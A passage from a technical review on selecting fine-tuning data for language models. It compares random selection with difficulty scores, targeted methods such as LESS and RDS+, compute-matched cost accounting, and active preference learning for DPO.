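Selecting one example per cluster beat random selection at four of the five sizes, by up to two points. It lost at 5% because of HumanEval, where it scored 31.8 and random selection scored 36.5. HumanEval is small, so neither the cluster method's leads nor its one loss is very reliable. Random selection beat all four difficulty scores at every size except 10%. The most striking failure was at 1%, where the model trained on the 500 highest-perplexity examples scored 11.5 on BBH, compared with 47.4 for random selection. Answers in the wrong format may explain part of this gap,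 as in some earlier experiments.

In an earlier version of their abstract, Pandia and colleagues wrote that difficulty scores always do worse than random selection. They later changed "always" to "often", which fits their results better.

### Repetition in the data

Accuracy on the three question-answering datasets stopped rising by the time the models had trained on half the data, both with random selection and with most of the scores. Past that point, a method can't gain much by choosing better examples.

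Diminishing returns limit what selection can add even before performance plateaus. Sorscher and colleagues cite a large language model whose pretraining loss is proportional to P^(−0.095), where P is the number of training examples. If a selection method made every example as useful as two random ones, the loss would fall by only about 6%. Fine-tuning has different curves, but a flat curve limits the gain from selection in the same way at any stage of training.

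Random subsets also resemble one another. In experiments with a very small language model, *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) found that independent random subsets of moderate or large size had nearly identical token frequencies, and that results varied less between random seeds as the subsets grew. A developer who draws one large random subset is therefore unlikely to get a bad one.

Redundancy doesn't explain why IFD trailed random selection by four points on OpenHermes, since interchangeable examples would have given equal scores. Redundancy is also an argument for selection. Sorscher and colleagues take the slow improvement from adding random data as evidence that many examples are redundant and that a good method could discard them.

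### What the model already knows

Zhou and colleagues argued in LIMA that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, a view known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. If they are right, fine-tuning needs only enough data to bring out existing abilities, and many different subsets should work.

The hypothesis was hard to test while terms such as "knowledge" remained vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a measurable quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

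C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The program may contain a prompt, a few added parameters or compressed training data. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. For some combinations of model and task, 151 kilobytes (about 1.2 million bits) were enough for strong performance. Ten thousand average OpenHermes examples contain 3.54 million tokens, so they would supply as much information if each token carried a third of a bit relevant to the task. This rough comparison suggests that a random subset of ordinary size can easily contain enough information.

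This explanation is weaker for models that have only been pretrained. In the same experiments, these models typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their best scores, while post-trained models needed far shorter ones. Most selection studies start from pretrained-only models, so the choice of data could still matter in those studies. Critics of the hypothesis have also pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with a lot of additional fine-tuning.

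Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give an example in which the models already had the abilities the benchmark measured. They fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. The best of 15 training set-ups scored 76.5 on a Greek benchmark, slightly below the 77.2 of the model before fine-tuning, although the fine-tuned models now reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. Training on 15,607 of the 59,107 reasoning examples, chosen by a score that rewards backtracking and checking, did no better than training on the same number drawn at random. Changing only the random seed could move accuracy by 7.7 points, so the comparison would have missed anything but a large effect.

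### What pruning theory predicts

Mathematical models of data pruning can predict when a score should beat random selection. Sorscher and colleagues studied a perceptron, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. They assumed random inputs in N dimensions and labels that always match a "teacher" boundary. An imperfect "probe" classifier scores each example by its margin, which is its distance from the probe's boundary. Examples with smaller margins count as harder.

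The best choice depends on the ratio of examples to dimensions in the original pool. When data is abundant, hard examples are better than a random subset because they show exactly where the boundary lies. When data is scarce, hard examples are worse than random and easy ones are better, since the model first has to learn roughly where the boundary is. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal when training an image classifier on CIFAR-10.

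The benefit also depends on how accurate the score is. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. Instruction-tuning studies often keep 1% to 10% of the pool, which by this reasoning would require a very accurate score.

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) explains why strict selection can fail however large the pool is. A method that keeps the best-scoring fraction r of the data takes all its examples from one region of the space of possible examples. Enlarging the pool adds more examples from that region but none from outside it. A random subset of a growing pool eventually represents the whole space, so the error of a model trained on it approaches the lowest that the model can achieve.

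For two-class problems in which some inputs can have either label, Ayed and Hayou prove that, with a sufficiently large model, any score that depends on the labels leaves a permanent excess error once r is small enough. They also prove, without requiring a large model, that for practically any continuous score there is some data distribution on which the method fails in this way, although a developer's own data may not have that distribution.

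The proofs assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss and that the model stays the same size while the data grows without limit. The second assumption poorly fits fine-tuning billions of parameters on a few thousand examples, and Ayed and Hayou acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover models that grow along with the data. But their experiments with image classifiers agree with the theorems. Three scores generally did worse than random selection when used to keep less than about 30% of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, although one nearly matched it in some runs.

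Their remedy is to spend part of the budget on random examples from the rejected region and give those examples more weight in training. If a developer keeps 20% of the pool and spends a tenth of that budget on random examples, each random example counts 41 times as much as a selected one. In theory, this removes the permanent error. It improved the image classifiers trained on a small fraction of the data, but it did not reliably beat random selection.

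The two theories are compatible. In the perceptron model, each input has only one possible label and a flat boundary separates the labels exactly, so a few examples near the boundary can determine the rest. Ayed and Hayou allow for ambiguous labels and more flexible models, which require evidence from the whole input space.

Later work confirms the main prediction for abundant data but corrects a detail. Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, analyses a linear classifier trained with squared loss, assuming correct labels and a perfect score. The best subset has about 2N hard examples but leaves out those right next to the boundary, which Sorscher and colleagues' rule would keep. With 40 dimensions and a pool of 4,000 examples, the paper's formulas give an error of about 21% for 80 random examples, 2.4% for the whole pool and 0.23% for the best 80. Keeping the very hardest examples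 instead gives about 0.27%. Both selected subsets do far better than the random one, but a perfect score already contains the boundary that the model has to learn.

Dohmatob finds that when data is scarce, it is best to keep the easiest 54% of the data if the score is perfect, and all of it if the score is uninformative.

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) also consider label quality in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*. They simulated small and large datasets with good and poor labels, and compared hard examples with random subsets of the same size. A small subset of hard examples gave the lowest error only when there was plenty of data and the labels were good. In the other three cases, keeping all the data worked best. On ImageNet, they used a model to label images and then choose which to keep. Easy examples worked better when that model was trained on 160,000 images, and hard ones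 when it was trained on 1.2 million.

The paper also uses the theory to explain results on AIME, a mathematics competition. In published results, 1,000 curated examples gave a higher average score than the 59,000 they came from (56.7% against 53.3%), while scores on the hardest questions generally rose with more data. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not include a random set of 1,000 examples, so it cannot show how much curation contributed.

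### When random selection should lose

Random selection keeps a pool's errors along with its variety. If 30% of the answers are wrong, about 30% of a random subset will be wrong too. A checker that removes nine in ten of the wrong answers and none of the right ones would reduce that share to about 4%. To get a similar benefit, a selection score has to recognize errors. Ayed and Hayou ran a simulation with noisy labels and a score that favours large gradients. When they kept 20% of the data, the selected examples mostly had the less likely label for their position. A difficulty score can therefore do worse than random selection on noisy pools, which need filtering most.

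A random draw is also a poor way to find rare examples. If one example in 1,000 teaches a particular skill, a random subset of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, which matters for rare safety-relevant prompts. Balancing by source or cluster can help if the rare examples form a group of their own. A random subset also roughly keeps the pool's proportions, which may not suit the developer's purpose even when every kind of example is common, as with the pool that Open Orca dominated.

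The mismatch is greatest when the target task is unlike most of the pool, which is one of the conditions that favour targeted selection. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports that, with large models and datasets, similarity-based selection consistently beat training on all the data. The paper leaves open why this selection method works and whether smaller models would benefit too.

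## Charging selection for its own compute

In a compute-matched comparison, the random baseline is trained further, using as much extra compute as the selection method uses to score the pool. The most accurate method at equal dataset size can then be one of the worst uses of compute, and the comparison favours simple methods that match words or embeddings. How much the ranking changes depends on the size of the trained model, the number of tasks that share the scores, and whether more random data would help at all.

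### Two optimization problems

Yin and Rush write the usual selection problem as

maximize P(T(S)) over all subsets S of the pool D, subject to |S| ≤ K

T(S) is the model trained on S, P is its performance on the target task, and K is the largest number of examples allowed. The problem does not limit the compute used for scoring, so a method may use any amount to find S.

Their second problem has the same objective but a different limit:

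cost of training on S + Σ (cost of scoring x, for every x in D) ≤ K

K is now an amount of compute. The sum runs over the whole pool D because the rejected examples need scores too. Scoring therefore takes the same compute whether a method keeps 1% of the pool or 50%, and only the rest of K is left for training. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) uses this formulation for compute-aware selection.

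Some methods that take a compute budget into account leave out the compute used for selection. In *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection*, Wan, Zhang and Jin (2025) look for the subset that gives the best model after a fixed number of training steps, but they don't count the search for that subset toward the limit. They report that their search runs 3 to 20 times faster than conventional versions of the same optimization. This speedup does not show how their method compares with a random draw, which needs no search.

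A small experiment in the paper supports its main argument that the best data depends on the training budget. Wan and colleagues trained a small network to fit a curve that combines a straight line with a ripple. With little compute, the network did better when trained on samples that showed only the line, but with more compute it did better when trained on samples from the whole curve. Selecting data by a score that ignores the training budget can therefore lead to the wrong choice, even if the score takes no compute to calculate.

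### Counting the operations

When a model with N parameters reads one token, it performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. This is a forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes about twice as much. That gives two rules of thumb:

- scoring with one forward pass: 2N operations per token
- training: 6N operations per token

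Yin and Rush also count the operations in the attention layers, which brings training Llama-2-7B to 4.69 × 10^10 operations per token, 12% more than the rule of thumb. Their pool has about 271,000 examples and nearly 100 million tokens, so one epoch takes about 4.7 × 10^18 operations. They estimate the scoring costs of four methods as follows:

- **BM25**, a word-matching formula from search engines, runs on a single processor core. They enter a nominal 10^8 operations.
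- **Embedding similarity** uses an encoder with 220 million parameters. One forward pass over the pool takes 2 × 2.2 × 10^8 × 10^8 = 4.4 × 10^16 operations.
- **Perplexity** needs one forward pass of the 7-billion-parameter model, about a third of an epoch of training, or 1.5 × 10^18.
- **LESS** needs 8.3 × 10^18, more than training on the whole pool.

Yin and Rush estimate that LESS uses as much compute as 1.8 epochs of training on the full pool. The warm-up accounts for 0.2 epochs, since it trains for four epochs on 5% of the data. Computing the gradients accounts for the other 1.6. Yin and Rush assume that this step needs eight times as much compute as the warm-up because, in the original LESS experiments, it took 48 hours on one A100 GPU and the warm-up took six. Ivison and colleagues give a higher estimate, counting a full gradient computation at each of three checkpoints, which alone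 equals three epochs.

Scoring takes a smaller share of the total compute when the trained model is larger than the scoring model. The table shows scoring compute as a percentage of the compute for one training epoch, with the scoring model held fixed (at 7 billion parameters for perplexity and LESS).

| Method | Training a 7B model | Training a 13B model | Training a 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
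| BM25 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 33% | 17% | 3% |
| LESS | 176% | 94% | 16% |

These percentages also show how much extra data the random baseline can use for the same compute. With a 7-billion-parameter model, choosing 5% of the pool by perplexity and training on it takes as much compute as training on a random 38%. Choosing the 5% with LESS takes as much as training on the whole pool for 1.8 epochs, while choosing it with embeddings takes only as much as training on a random 5.9%.

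### What changed across 600 models

Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models to test whether the scores that need more compute were worth it. They used Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Llama-3-8B as a check. They compared random selection with the four methods above, using MMLU, BBH and IFEval as targets. Subsets contained between 2.5% and 50% of the tokens, and some runs used the full pool. They repeated each run with five random seeds at the two smallest sizes and three at the others.

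LESS consistently did best when only training compute counted, and perplexity came closest to it. When scoring compute counted too, BM25 and embedding similarity clearly beat both at 7 billion parameters. The results for Llama-3-8B were nearly identical. At 13 billion, BM25 and embedding similarity were still the better choice overall, although perplexity overtook embedding similarity on MMLU once the subset was larger than 5% of the data.

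The ranking of the methods changed when the model being trained had 70 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model still produced the scores, so perplexity and LESS now took little compute relative to training. Both beat BM25 and embedding similarity once the subsets exceeded 5% of the tokens.

The methods that did well at the smaller model sizes were forms of targeted selection that need little compute, though this result is sometimes read as a win for random selection. BM25 and the embeddings both compare pool examples with sample questions from the target task. They chose similar subsets, while LESS chose the most distinctive ones. A developer with a query set and limited compute can therefore try word matching first, since it takes hardly more compute than a random draw.

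### How the 5x and 10x ratios arise

To estimate when the expensive methods start to pay off, Yin and Rush fitted a curve to each method's results:

P(k) = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) × (1 − exp(−λ × C(k) / C(D)))

P₀ is the score before training, P_max is the highest score the model can reach, and C(k) is the cost of scoring the pool and training on k examples. C(D) is the cost of training on everything, and λ describes how quickly the method turns compute into performance. In an illustrative simulation, λ is 5 for random selection and 10 for a word-matching method. With compute equal to a tenth of an epoch, random selection would achieve 39% of the possible improvement and word matching 63%.

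The formula has two questionable features. It assumes that every method reaches the same ceiling after a full epoch, so no subset can beat the whole pool. It also treats scoring as directly improving the model, because C(k) is above zero even when k is zero. Yin and Rush let P₀ and the ceiling vary between methods when fitting the curves, which can correct for this but makes λ hard to interpret.

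They then extrapolated from the curves for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to larger trained models, keeping the scoring model the same. Perplexity would reach the compute-optimal frontier, the best score any method had achieved at each compute level, when the trained model was about 5 times the size of the scoring model, or 35 billion parameters. LESS would reach it at about 10 times, or 70 billion.

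The results at 70 billion parameters fit the estimate for LESS. The study has no model between 13 and 70 billion, so the ratio of 5 for perplexity is an extrapolation. Both ratios come from one model family, one pool and one epoch of training. Training for several epochs would make scoring a smaller part of total compute, although repeating data also brings smaller gains.

Sharing scores between tasks has a similar effect. LESS can compute the pool's gradients once and compare them with the sample questions of many tasks. For MMLU with a 7-billion-parameter model, Yin and Rush found that LESS reached the frontier when 10 tasks shared the gradient computation and passed it at 20. With a 13-billion-parameter model, it reached the frontier at 5 tasks and passed it at 10. On BBH, it reached the frontier at 10 tasks with the smaller model and 5 with the larger one.

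On MMLU and BBH, LESS seems to become worthwhile once scoring takes a little under a fifth of a training epoch's compute per task. The figure at break-even is 18% for the 7-billion-parameter model (at 10 tasks), 19% for the 13-billion-parameter model (at 5 tasks), and about 18% at the 10x size ratio. On IFEval, LESS reached the frontier with fewer tasks, 5 with the smaller model and 2 with the larger. All these thresholds are approximate because Yin and Rush give results for only a few numbers of tasks.

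The cost rules can be combined to find the random subset that a method has to beat. If a method selects a fraction f of the pool, the baseline can train for the same number of epochs on the fraction

f + (s × n) / (N × E × M)

Here s is the compute needed to score the pool with a model as large as the trained one, measured in epochs (a third for one forward pass, 1.8 for LESS). The sizes of the scoring and trained models are n and N, E is the number of epochs, and M is the number of tasks that share the scores. If ten tasks share LESS scores and each selects 5% of the pool for one epoch, LESS has to beat training on a random 23% of the pool.

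### RDS+ on a pool of 5.8 million examples

Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+, which needs a full forward pass over the pool, can pay off even when the scoring model is as large as the trained one. They trained for two epochs and assumed 2,048 tokens per example, the length at which they cut off longer texts. For a pool of P examples and a subset of D, their cost rules are

random selection: 2 × 2,048 × 6N × D

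RDS+: 2 × 2,048 × 2N × P + 2 × 2,048 × 6N × D

The leading 2 in the training compute formula stands for the two epochs. The scoring compute formula has the same factor, unexplained, although one forward pass over the pool should not need it.

For a model with 7 billion parameters and a pool of 5.82 million examples, scoring takes 3.3 × 10^20 operations. Training on 326,000 selected examples takes 5.6 × 10^19, so scoring takes about six times as much compute as training. With the same total compute, a developer could train on 2.27 million random examples. For a pool of P examples, the rule gives the random baseline an extra P/3 examples, or P/6 if scoring needs only one pass.

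| Examples selected by RDS+ | Random examples at equal compute, published rule | Random examples at equal compute, one scoring pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.95 million | 0.98 million |
| 326,000 | 2.27 million | 1.30 million |
| 1 million | 2.94 million | 1.97 million |
| 2.5 million | 4.44 million | 3.47 million |

At small budgets, this comparison is very hard on RDS+ because it sets 10,000 selected examples against nearly 2 million random ones. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ became worth its compute at about 326,000 examples. With hundreds of thousands to millions of examples, it beat source-balanced random selection by two points on average while using less compute. Without the doubled scoring compute, it would probably become worthwhile with fewer examples.

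The conclusion is similar when RDS+ is compared with training on the full pool, which takes about 10^21 operations. RDS+ with 326,000 examples scores almost the same using 39% of that compute, and would use 22% with only one scoring pass.

RDS+ compares better with random selection at larger scales because its scoring compute stays constant while extra random data helps less and less. The RDS+ study also scored the pool once for seven tasks and trained one model for all of them, whereas Yin and Rush selected data for each task separately. Their whole pool was smaller than the 326,000 examples at which RDS+ matched random selection at equal total compute. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, and neither shows that compute-intensive scoring is worth the compute for a small dataset and a single task.

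The break-even point on a real cluster can be quite different from the calculated one, because operation counts do not translate directly into time. Ivison and colleagues needed 87 GPU-hours on H100s to process their second pool, of 4.8 million examples. Their largest training run, on 2.5 million examples, took 496 GPU-hours. At that speed, 87 GPU-hours would be enough to train on about 440,000 more examples. At the speed they report for training on 10,000 examples with a single GPU, it would be enough for 1.7 million.

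### The bill in dollars and hours

Diddee and Ippolito estimated what a user would pay to apply three methods to their four datasets. They assumed the user would rent a machine with eight A6000 GPUs for about $8 an hour. AlpaGasus needs no rented GPUs, because the user pays for ratings from GPT-3.5 instead.

| Dataset | AlpaGasus | IFD | DEITA | Training on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (15,000 examples) | $4 | $32, 4.1 hours | $10, 1.3 hours | $5, 0.7 hours |
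| Alpaca (52,000) | $13 | $111, 14.3 hours | $34, 4.3 hours | $16, 2 hours |
| FLAN (88,000) | $21 | $188, 24.1 hours | $57, 7.3 hours | $29, 3.7 hours |
| Evol (200,000) | $50 | $427, 54.8 hours | $130, 16.7 hours | $216, 27 hours |

Scoring by IFD took two to seven times as much compute as training on the full dataset, for all four datasets. DEITA took more compute than full training on three of them. AlpaGasus always took less, but on the three smaller datasets it still used at least 70% as much as full training. Training on the selected subset would then take additional compute.

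The high figure for IFD probably has more to do with slow software than with the method. IFD needs at most two forward passes over the data, or about 4N operations per token. Three epochs of training, which Diddee and Ippolito used, need 18N, so scoring should take no more than 22% of the compute of full training. In practice, computing the losses took 15 minutes per 1,000 examples on eight GPUs. In DEITA's timings, switching from ordinary code to vLLM, a library for running language models quickly, cut the time to score 1,000 examples from 120 minutes to two.

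They also applied the same scoring time per example to every dataset, although training on an Evol example took about 3.5 times as long as training on an Alpaca one. If scoring time also depends on the dataset, some of the ratios in the table are wrong. The table still gives a useful estimate of the compute a user would have needed with the published code, but better software could change the conclusion for IFD.

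### What else belongs on the bill

Many scores need a trained model before they can rank anything. Pandia and colleagues point out that all but one of the difficulty scores they tested require training on the full dataset first, and one of these, pointwise V-usable information, requires it twice. These scores cannot save compute in a single use, since the developer has already done the full training run that selection was meant to avoid. Perplexity needs only one forward pass, as does Pandia and colleagues' own clustering method.

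The warm-up adds uncertainty as well as compute. In *Let the Target Select for Itself*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran LESS with six different sets of warm-up data and kept everything else the same. The top 500 examples from any two runs overlapped by 7% to 67%. Models trained on the resulting subsets scored from 57.4 to 62.6 on TyDiQA, compared with 62.3 for the full pool. A developer who repeats the warm-up to get a reliable selection should count the compute used by every repetition.

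Storage can also be a constraint. The gradient features for LESS took up 17.7 GB in the original experiments. Yang and colleagues measured about 35 GB for LESS across four pools, compared with 26 MB for ToV. Their own method, TACS, needed 6.5 MB. Like ToV, TACS trains briefly on the target examples, but it compares each pool example's loss at two saved checkpoints. It favours the examples whose loss fell by the largest proportion.

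Tuning a method's settings adds to the cost of selection, and so does choosing between methods. A developer who scores Alpaca with all three methods in the table and keeps the best one spends about $158, ten times the cost of training on the full dataset. This does not include the training runs needed to compare the methods.

Studies that report the full bill find very different shares for selection:

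- *DAiSy* (2026), a paper on selecting pretraining data, measured an earlier method called MATES. It spent 37 of its 66.5 GPU-hours, or 56%, on training its scoring model and scoring documents. DAiSy itself adds about 5.6% to the operations needed for training.
- *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) used 76.5 of 184 GPU-hours, or 42%, to select medical text for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The paper acknowledges that training on fewer tokens does not by itself prove a saving in total compute.
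- *Flatter Tokens are More Valuable for Speculative Draft Model Training* (2026) spent 2,242 seconds on selection, 3.85% of the time needed to train without it. The model being trained was a small one that guesses a larger model's next tokens. The reported speed-ups include the selection time.
- *Market-Driven Subset Selection for Budgeted Training* (2025) scored 7,473 mathematics problems in 0.08 GPU-hours, 2.3% of the time it spent on fine-tuning.

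The share for the draft model is low because the method scores the data with one forward pass and then trains for many epochs. The share for the mathematics problems is harder to generalize from. Fine-tuning took 3.5 GPU-hours for 100 steps with eight examples each, so training on an example took hundreds of times as long as scoring one. By the rules of thumb, the ratio should be about three if the same model does both. A small share may therefore result from slow training rather than from scoring that takes little compute.

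### A benchmark that let every method choose its best budget

The most complete compute-matched test uses image classifiers instead of language models. In *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured selection time and training time on the same machine and added them together. For each of eight time budgets on two datasets, every method could use the combination of subset size and number of epochs that gave it the best accuracy.

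Simple strategies won at all 16 budgets, ahead of every method that had to process the whole dataset before choosing examples. The winners were random subsets with equal numbers from each class, a new random subset in every epoch, or the full data for fewer epochs. At the smallest budgets, the methods whose selection time Liu and Han had measured could not finish selecting examples.

Herding, one of the best methods, picks examples whose average features stay close to the average for their class. Between 95% and nearly 100% of its measured selection time did not depend on the size of the subset. On ImageNet, choosing 5% of the images took between 62% and 77% of the total time for the methods timed.

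A selection method can improve accuracy and still be a poor use of compute. When Herding selected 10% of Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs, it beat random selection by 3.9 points but took 2.65 times as long overall. Random selection could have achieved the same accuracy with about 14% of the images, and a model could have trained on a random 30% in the time Herding took.

Even if the compute used for selection were not counted, Herding would not have won at any of the 16 budgets. Training on the full data for fewer epochs, or on a new random subset each epoch, gave better accuracy for the same training time. A single random subset reused every epoch is therefore not always the strongest random baseline. When the pool is large, the baseline should probably use its extra compute on new examples before repeating old ones.

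These classifiers were trained from scratch, usually for up to 200 epochs, so the results may not carry over to language models. Fine-tuning a language model usually takes only a few epochs, which makes scoring a larger share of the total compute. But a pretrained language model can often score examples without the extra training that many of the image methods needed.

Liu and Han also tried to reduce the compute that selection takes. When they ran Herding on only half of the images, it kept 92% of its lead over random selection with a 5% subset and 73% with a 10% subset. Running it on a fifth of the images cut selection time from 3,876 seconds to 841. Scoring only a random part of the pool is an obvious approach to try with language models too, since most of the compute goes to examples that the method rejects.

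### When a full charge is unfair

Charging one training run for all the scoring exaggerates the cost if other runs will use the same scores. Yang and colleagues give formulas for the GPU-hours that three targeted methods need with a 3-billion-parameter model, for p pools and t target tasks:

| Method | GPU-hours for selection |
|---|---|
| LESS | 46.38p + 0.15pt |
| ToV | 1.06p + 10.04pt |
| TACS | 2.64t + 4.21pt |

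For one pool and one task, LESS takes 46.5 GPU-hours, ToV 11.1 and TACS 6.9. LESS can reuse the pool's gradients, so each additional task adds only 0.15 GPU-hours. With a single pool, it takes fewer total GPU-hours than ToV from five tasks and fewer than TACS from seven. TACS can reuse its training on the target examples when a new pool arrives, but it has to process every pool again for each new task. A comparison on only one task would make LESS look far worse than it is for a developer who trains many specialized models.

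Reusing a selected subset, however, cannot bring its total compute below that of a random subset of the same size. Liu and Han consider a developer who selects a subset once and trains on it R times. The total is the compute for selection plus R times the compute for one training run on the subset. As R grows, this soon falls below the compute needed to train on all the data R times. But a random subset saves just as much training compute and needs almost none for selection. A larger R shrinks the extra compute per run but never eliminates it, so selection is worthwhile only if it gives better accuracy than the random subset.

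A smaller scoring model can also reduce the compute needed for selection. Ivison and colleagues ran RDS+ with eight scoring models and trained eight models on the data each one chose. The trained models averaged 61.9 on data chosen by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 63.0 on data chosen by Llama-2-7B, and about 62.5 on data chosen by the largest scoring models, which have 70 billion parameters. Scoring with the smallest model takes roughly a fifth as much compute as scoring with Llama-2-7B and lowers the average by about one point. The experiment has no random baseline, so it does not show how much of the advantage over random selection remains. A fair test should use the version of a method that needs the least compute and still works well.

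Matching compute also assumes that extra compute would help the random baseline, which is not always true. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on random subsets averaged 48.1 on TyDiQA across the four pools. Training on the full pools gave only 52.0, while LESS reached 59.7 and TACS 60.9. More random data from the same pools would probably not have closed that gap, since training on all of the data did not. A developer who needs the accuracy of LESS or TACS but wants to spend less compute on scoring therefore has reason to look for a more efficient selection method rather than select at random.

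In the same experiments, selection sometimes helped too little to justify almost any extra compute. On MMLU and BBH, none of the three methods beat random selection by more than half a point on average, and the model's average score across the pools was higher before fine-tuning than after training on any of the selected subsets. LESS took about 187 GPU-hours for the four pools and three tasks, but it barely helped on two of those tasks.

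Compute may also be the wrong thing to limit. In *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, Zhang, Wang and Li (2026) consider a developer with a fixed budget to buy training examples at different prices. Their method sets how many examples to take from each subject area, then takes the highest-scoring ones in each. It reached at least 89% of the best achievable performance at every budget they tested. The budget covers only the data, although the method also needs trial training runs to choose the mixture. Leaving out the trial runs is reasonable if the data costs far more than the compute, but not if the data is free.

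The same reasoning applies when people have to label the selected examples. Extra compute cannot replace missing labels, so a random baseline gains little from more training time without more labels. The selection method and the random baseline should have the same total budget, covering both labels and scoring at their actual prices.

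## Choosing which preference pairs to label

In preference tuning, a developer can choose which pairs to label before paying for the labels. The budget is then the number of judgements, and a useful selection method produces a better model than random selection with the same budget. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) reported such gains in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on newer models and found that random pairs usually did as well or better.

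### An early warning about active learning

Active learning uses the model being trained to help choose which examples to label. The developer labels a small random sample, trains a model on it, and uses that model to score the unlabelled examples. People then label the highest-scoring ones, often those the model is least certain about, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

*Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) compared this procedure with labelling randomly chosen examples on four text-classification datasets, using three types of model and averaging over ten runs. Active learning did better in only 60.9% of cases. At least one scoring rule beat random selection in 75% of the set-ups, but a developer has to pick a rule in advance. Testing the rules first requires labelling a random sample, which uses up the labels that active learning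 was meant to save.

Labelled data also tends to stay in use longer than the model used to select it. When Lowell and colleagues trained one type of model on data selected with another, the selected data beat random data in only 37.5% of cases. For finding names in text, however, active learning consistently helped, even after a change of model.

### How active preference learning chooses pairs

Muldrew and colleagues adapted active learning to DPO. The fullest version of their method repeats five steps:

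1. Draw a large random batch of prompts and have the current model write several responses to each.
2. Rank the prompts by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its response, and keep the highest. With N sampled responses, the estimate is H(x) ≈ −(1/N) Σ log p(yₙ | x).
3. Take two responses to each remaining prompt and keep the pairs with the largest implicit reward margin, |r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)|.
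4. Ask a person or a judge model which response in each pair is better.
5. Update the model with DPO, whose loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The implicit reward r comes from the model itself:

r(x, y) = β log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

Here p is the current model's probability for the response and p_ref is the probability before preference tuning. The constant β controls how close training keeps the model to its starting point, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A response has a positive implicit reward if training has made it more likely. The random baseline skips steps 2 and 3.

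The case for choosing pairs with large margins is that the model may be confidently wrong about them. DPO weights each pair in its update by σ(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w)). With a margin of 2, the weight is 0.88 if the model ranks the responses wrongly and 0.12 if it ranks them correctly. A pair with zero margin has a weight of 0.5. Large-margin pairs therefore get more weight on average only if the model ranks them wrongly more than half the time. This is most plausible early in training, when Muldrew and colleagues also expect their criterion to help.

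### Random pairs against active selection

Oh and colleagues tested the combination of entropy and margin on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 10,000 examples each for harmlessness and helpfulness from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and another 10,000 from UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses, then ran 625 steps of DPO on pairs that the model generated during training. Both methods had the same label budget and training settings, and each result is an average over three seeds.

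The judges ranged from weak to strong. DeBERTa is a small, older reward model, Skywork is a strong open one, and Beaver is a reward model trained for safety. Oh and colleagues also used three sizes of GPT-5. In each experiment, the judge that labelled the training pairs also measured the trained model's win rate against the model before DPO. The table gives win rates in percent, with random selection first and active selection second.

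| Dataset and judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | 86.3 / 87.5 | 60.2 / 60.5 | 54.9 / 75.9 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | 73.7 / 96.5 | 97.9 / 96.7 | 78.9 / 97.4 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | 77.1 / 72.7 | 60.9 / 61.5 | 73.6 / 72.7 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85.5 / 78.5 | 85.1 / 66.4 | 68.5 / 65.1 |
| Helpfulness, DeBERTa | 96.1 / 91.5 | 89.0 / 87.7 | 92.9 / 81.6 |
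| Helpfulness, Skywork | 92.5 / 72.0 | 62.3 / 64.3 | 70.3 / 68.7 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 80.7 / 43.9 | 74.3 / 63.1 | 77.3 / 62.1 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | 45.9 / 53.4 | 42.6 / 61.5 | 53.0 / 56.0 |

Oh and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B only on UltraFeedback with the GPT-5 judges. Random selection won 54.7% of comparisons against the starting model when GPT-5 judged, 58.1% with GPT-5-mini and 53.4% with GPT-5-nano. Active selection won 49.0%, 51.6% and 49.1%, so it hardly improved on the starting model.

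Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection has little or no advantage over random selection, but their results somewhat favor random selection. Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons, including all six with GPT-5 judges, and its median lead was 1.6 points. Active selection led by more than three points in five comparisons, all in settings where at least some of the random runs appear to have failed badly.

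One cycle of generating, selecting and training also took about 20 times as long with active selection, at 180.93 seconds on an H200 GPU compared with 8.95 seconds for random selection. If the GPU costs $4 an hour, the extra time costs about 19 cents per cycle, which is less than one human label but enough to buy at least 19 labels from an AI judge. The extra cost could therefore be worthwhile with human labels, but only if active selection reduced the number needed, and there was no sign of that in these experiments.

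### Higher win rates, lower benchmark scores
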